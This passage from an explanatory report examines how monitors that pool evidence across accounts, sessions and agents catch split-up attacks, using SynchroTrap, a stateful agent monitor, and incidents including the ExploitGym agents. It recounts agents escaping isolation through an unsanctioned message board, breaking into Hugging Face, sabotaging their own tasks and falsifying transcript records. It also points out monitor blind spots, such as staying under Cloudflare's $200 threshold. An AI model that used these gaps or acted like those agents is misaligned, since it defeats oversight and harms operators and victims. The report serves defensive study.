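3. It calculated the two users' similarity over a period such as a week. This was the number of matches divided by the total number of actions, with each matched pair counted once.
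4. It linked users whose similarity passed a threshold and put everyone connected by a chain of links into one cluster.
5. It discarded any cluster below 200 accounts.

If one user uploads 10 photos from an address, another uploads 12, and 8 of the uploads match, their similarity is 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 57%. Two people who happen to upload a photo in the same hour once a week would be much less similar if both were active on other days. The third step therefore filters out many coincidences before they can form chains.

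SynchroTrap compared only users who had acted on the same object, because comparing all of Facebook's more than 600 million daily users with one another would have taken far too much computing. It also examined each kind of activity separately, since attackers often coordinate only one kind. The table gives the results for August 2013.

| Activity | Object that had to match | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
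| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liking a page | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing an app | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | Network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | Network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

By grouping accounts, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns, which involved more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's other systems had caught only 24% of the accounts it found through page likes, 11% of those through Instagram follows and 2% of those through logins.

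The precision figures come from random samples that Facebook's security staff checked by hand. Even 99% precision implies about 7,300 wrongly identified accounts in the first row. The study doesn't show what share of all malicious accounts SynchroTrap found, because nobody had a full list.

The minimum cluster size helps explain the high precision. Facebook's security team chose 200 accounts because almost all the accounts in clusters above that size were malicious. The running example's 20 accounts would have fallen far below this minimum, however closely they worked together.

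An account in a malicious cluster could belong to an innocent person. Among the accounts reviewed for app installs, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners, while 29% were fake from the start. Facebook therefore cancelled only those actions by a detected account that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster. It also gave the accounts tests such as CAPTCHAs, but between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught again, some after passing the test.

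Attackers could avoid SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time, addresses or targets. Cao and colleagues argue that this would cost attackers more and earn them less. They also prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one object without forming similar pairs. But with one-hour matching windows over a week, that limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to constrain attackers, so any protection comes from the added cost.

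SynchroTrap also depends on accounts repeating each other's actions, such as following the same Instagram user. Twenty accounts that each do a different part of a cyberattack may have no actions in common.

### A monitor that groups requests by subject

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for that second case. It is stateful, meaning that it judges each request using evidence kept from earlier sessions and other accounts. It groups requests by content and doesn't try to find out who owns an account, so opening a new account does not by itself stop it from linking a user's requests.

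To test it, they first built an attack in which one AI model planned a cybersecurity task and gave small parts of it to other agents. Each agent had a fresh conversation and saw only what looked like ordinary engineering work. The planner solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with help from stronger agents. At modest false alarm rates, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks split up within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across several.

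The stateful monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor rates the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
2. **Embed.** The system turns the same text into an embedding.
3. **Assign.** It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. If none is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest ones, and the system adjusts their centres.
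4. **Add up.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious entries, without duplicates. The system adds up the highest k scores and checks whether the sum passes a threshold and whether at least k earlier entries were suspicious enough individually.
5. **Review.** If the cluster passes, or the new request has a high score itself, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to allow the request.

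The fourth step lets several moderate scores trigger a review that none would trigger alone. The fifth can find evidence that appears only when requests are read together, but only if the relevant requests reach the same cluster and score high enough to be passed to the model. The model is also instructed to give more weight to suspicious steps that recur across sessions than to repetition within one session.

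Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Because the language model reads only a few clusters, about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than under a standard monitor.

### Results with more benign traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks, one at a time, among benign conversations and repeated the test with five different samples of benign traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as a false positive if it had at least one refusal.

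| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, with looser thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, with looser thresholds | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better at both traffic levels. Its advantage at a false positive rate of 1.47% was about 11 percentage points, or five or six of the 50 attacks. In the last comparison, it caught the same share of attacks with less than half as many false positives.

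Its recall fell from over 81% to 65.8% when benign traffic increased tenfold, but dilution can't explain the whole fall. The standard monitor judges each conversation alone, so the amount of other traffic shouldn't affect it, yet its recall also fell, from 75.0% to 55%. A stricter limit on false positives probably explains much of both drops.

The comparison is clearer at the looser thresholds. With ten benign conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught up to 87.2% of attacks with no more than 3.09% false positives. With a hundred, it caught slightly fewer attacks (85.0%) and had more false positives (4.30%), as would be expected from dilution.

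For example, suppose 1% of benign requests get a high score, and a cluster goes to the language model once five of its requests have high scores. A cluster with 30 benign requests would reach five by chance about once in 86,000 cases, but one with 300 would do so about 18% of the time. The provider would have to raise the threshold, and a small attack might no longer reach it. Benign requests could also push the attack's requests out of the short list that the language model reads.

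### Two weaknesses in the clusters

Six people with full access to the monitor's scores and cluster assignments spent two months trying to defeat it. They made more than 100,000 attack attempts under 1,159 user names and found two main weaknesses.

The first problem was fragmentation. Related activity could end up in several neighbouring clusters, none of which had enough evidence for a prompt review. Brown and colleagues responded by widening the group, assigning each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The second problem was that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false positives. The monitor now removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious entries, which limits the benign material that a wider group brings in.

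The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. People who attempt them often reuse variants of the same text, even after switching accounts. As related attempts accumulated across sessions, the monitor flagged more of their requests, but longer conversations improved detection only up to a point.

### From simulated traffic to a real provider

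The benign conversations in the main tests came from existing datasets of coding-agent and web-chat records, which can't show how often innocent users on a real platform would form suspicious clusters. Hundreds of students might work on the same security exercise in one week, or many companies might immediately test their systems for a newly announced software flaw. Their requests would be similar, mildly suspicious and spread over many accounts, which is the same pattern the monitor is designed to detect in an attack.

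One planner also divided up each task in the test attacks, so the pieces may have had more in common than those of a scheme run by several people. The same policy forbade every exploit exercise, whereas a real provider has to distinguish permitted security testing from an attack.

Harmful conversations are also likely to be much rarer in practice. If each account on the example platform has ten conversations a week, the weekly total is 100,000. At most 60 of them would contain the scheme's flagged events. That is about 1,700 benign conversations for each harmful one, whereas Brown and colleagues' highest ratio was 100 to one.

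Even if the false positive rate stayed at 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 1,470 benign conversations a week on this platform. If the errors were independent, each week about 14% of innocent accounts would have at least one refusal. A provider with a million benign conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. If it sent these cases for review instead of refusing the requests, it would need a way to review 14,700 innocent conversations a day.

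## What deployed systems and incidents show about the unit

Incident reports cover real traffic rather than traffic created for research, but they often describe an attack at length and include only a sentence on how the company noticed it. This makes it hard to tell which unit of aggregation revealed the activity and which had missed it.

### An espionage campaign split into ordinary tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers' software divided each attack into technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and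 each task looked legitimate in isolation.

Anthropic's report explains the discovery only by stating that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". So the evidence built up over time, but it could have done so within one account or across several. The report doesn't credit the discovery to a monitor that joined separate sessions. It describes results combined across sessions, but the attackers' software combined them.

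The first alert probably revealed only part of the operation, because Anthropic kept identifying and banning accounts over the next ten days. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts, so outsiders can't tell how thinly the attackers had spread the work across them.

The campaign was also conspicuous. At its peak it made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, so Anthropic might have noticed it just by counting requests at almost any level. Its detection is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a slower campaign. Anthropic says it is developing new techniques for investigating "large-scale distributed cyber operations", which suggests it wasn't satisfied with its existing ones.

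### Model copying through 24,000 accounts

The relevant unit is clearer in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, over a period Anthropic doesn't specify.

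| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

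Account-level enforcement caught individual accounts but did not end the campaign because, according to Anthropic, the resellers behind these networks replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. This fragmented the campaign across accounts and diluted it within the reseller's traffic.

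Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average. But the accounts were of several types, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. A provider that compared accounts only with others of the same type would have divided the campaign into separate groups.

Anthropic also found DeepSeek's campaign, even though it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing may have helped Anthropic find it despite its small size. The post explains how Anthropic attributed the campaigns more clearly than how it first noticed them, so it's unclear which clue came first. Anthropic is also accusing competitors, and the post includes no account-level data that outsiders could check.

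### Isolated agents on a shared message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Many of the agents found a way to communicate with each other and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the group did. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

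OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of the agents used an unsanctioned message board on an internal server that supplied software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Here the scheme ran across a fleet of agents, with no outside customer involved. The whole fleet would have been too broad a unit to monitor, because even if it had only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were just 6% of them. The shared server was a closer fit. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, so a monitor that had found one attacker could have used the board to find many others.

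The agents could also have been grouped by task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that set. Suppose OpenAI had spread its agents evenly over the tasks, and 93% of the suspicious activity came from agents on the unsolved ones. Monitoring only those agents would have kept 93% of the signal and 22% of the benign activity. By the square-root law, the signal strength would be 0.93/√0.22, or about twice that of the whole fleet.

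### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning more on its staff's coding agents than on research runs such as these. It had also switched off its usual cybersecurity classifiers so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The alerts that went off came from infrastructure monitoring, which looks for events such as network scans and server failures.

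| Date | What came to light | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining disallowed internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert for network scanning led responders to a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after a server failure led responders to find that agents had taken control of the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
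| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert for unusual account activity led back to ExploitGym | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The evidence was fragmented among people as well as agents. The June responders knew about a message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and its significance. Combining alerts from different weeks would have shown those leaders a persistent problem instead of separate faults.

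Better monitoring of single agents might have been enough to raise the alarm. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says a review model it uses with coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both claims with hindsight and gives no false alarm rates. METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

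The group still matters for judging how serious an alert is. An agent that leaves a note on a server may look like a curiosity unless reviewers can see that it is one of 1,200 agents exchanging files in an organised operation. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that other agents could learn from the results. In a list of test scores, those runs would look like ordinary failures. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

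Reading activity across so many agents is expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credit to study roughly 1,300 transcripts and the board's messages. A routine monitor would read much less closely, but it would also have to cover the agents that never used the board.

The transcripts may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified some recorded actions or outputs in at least 96 of them, all in small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. That statement appears in a discussion of training, so the two findings may concern different runs. Still, a monitor that pooled METR's transcripts would have included the false entries.

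OpenAI now aims to monitor reasoning wherever a model has access to tools. It is also writing escalation rules that explicitly cover unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and building tools to stop every run of a chosen test at once. The report doesn't describe a score that adds up weak evidence across many agents.

Another OpenAI case involved the narrower choice between monitoring single steps and monitoring whole runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. In one example it describes, each step could look acceptable although the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

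### An alert that needs two baselines

Some monitoring products routinely combine levels. Lu, Johnson and Kumar describe one in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, a Cloudflare service that looks for unusually expensive AI sessions. A session triggers an alert only if its cost exceeds two limits. The first is twice the user's 95th-percentile session cost over the past 30 days (the cost that 95% of those sessions didn't exceed). The second is the company-wide 99th percentile, which is $200 in Cloudflare's own traffic.

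The table applies the rule to three invented sessions.

| Session cost | User's 95th percentile | More than twice the user's level? | Above $200? | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $5 | Yes | No | No |
| $500 | $400 | No | Yes | No |
| $500 | $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lu and colleagues justify the personal baseline with the example of an agent that always spends $5 and then has a $50 session, a change that a fixed limit could miss. But their full rule wouldn't flag that session either, because it falls below the company-wide limit of $200. That limit avoids alerts over small sums but also misses changes like this one.

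Staying below either threshold is enough to avoid Cloudflare's alert, so anyone who keeps each session under $200 can run as many as they like without triggering it. If each threshold had its own alert, a schemer would have to stay below both.

The personal baseline also adapts to sustained changes. If six of a user's 100 sessions in 30 days are equally expensive, the 95th percentile becomes the cost of one of those sessions, and another session at that cost no longer exceeds twice the 95th percentile. The alert could therefore catch the start of a lasting change and then stop. It also measures spending, not harm, and Cloudflare leaves it to an administrator to find out why a session was expensive.

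### Comparing an agent with its own past

Salesforce runs Agentforce, a platform where companies build their own AI agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a third-party summary of a March 2026 talk by two members of Salesforce's security team, describes a pilot monitor with separate baselines for users, agents and organisations. The monitor uses records of what each agent does, such as how often it queries a database and whether it reads fields it has never accessed before. Salesforce doesn't inspect customers' prompts for this purpose.

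According to the summary, profiling each agent within its organisation produces substantially fewer false alarms than profiling users alone. This is plausible because an agent built for one job behaves more predictably than a person, but the summary includes no figures for the comparison.

The monitor reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. About 12,000 agents are active each day, so an average agent would trigger a false alert at most about once in 400 days, even if every alert were false. But the low number of alerts doesn't show that they are correct, or how much the monitor misses. The team was still working on a formal record of which alerts had been right.

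According to the summary, unusual readings at all three levels are unlikely to occur together by chance. The readings aren't independent, though, because each session counts towards the totals for its user, its agent and its organisation. The overlap may be large. Salesforce monitors 55,000 organisations, so if each agent belongs to one of them, most have no active agent on a given day. Where an organisation has only one active agent, the agent and organisation baselines cover the same activity.

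A new agent produces extra false alarms for about its first 14 days, while the monitor learns what is normal for it. A scheme that kept moving to new agents would always be in that period.

A provider can't tell agents apart unless its records distinguish them. Salesforce had to change its records before it could use these levels, because its early logs showed what had happened but not which user or agent was responsible. OpenAI's research agents shared one login for the package server until the company removed that login from new runs in July.

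### The cases that nobody caught

Someone eventually noticed every disclosed case, so these cases are a poor guide to how schemers usually divide their work. Suppose 1,000 schemes on the example platform each put 60 flagged events into one account, and another 1,000 each spread 60 evenly over 20 accounts in one organisation. A provider with only an account alert would catch all of the first kind and about six of the second, so its public reports would suggest that schemers almost never use several accounts. With only an organisation alert, the provider would catch about 350 of each kind.

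Larger samples have the same problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and investigators identified them. The sample can show what detected misuse looks like, but not how much misuse went undetected because it was spread too thinly.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

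Published cases probably understate dilution in particular. Investigators who link several accounts can see that single-account alerts missed something, but when an account alert works, nobody has a reason to report that the platform total barely moved. The fact that fragmentation features more prominently in these cases therefore doesn't show that it is more common than dilution.

Reports from victims can reveal schemes that all of a provider's own alerts missed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. The companies connected their investigations after OpenAI found stolen credentials in its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. Such reports are less likely to reveal model copying, because the provider is the victim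 and has to find the pattern in its own traffic or hear about it from another company the same group has targeted.
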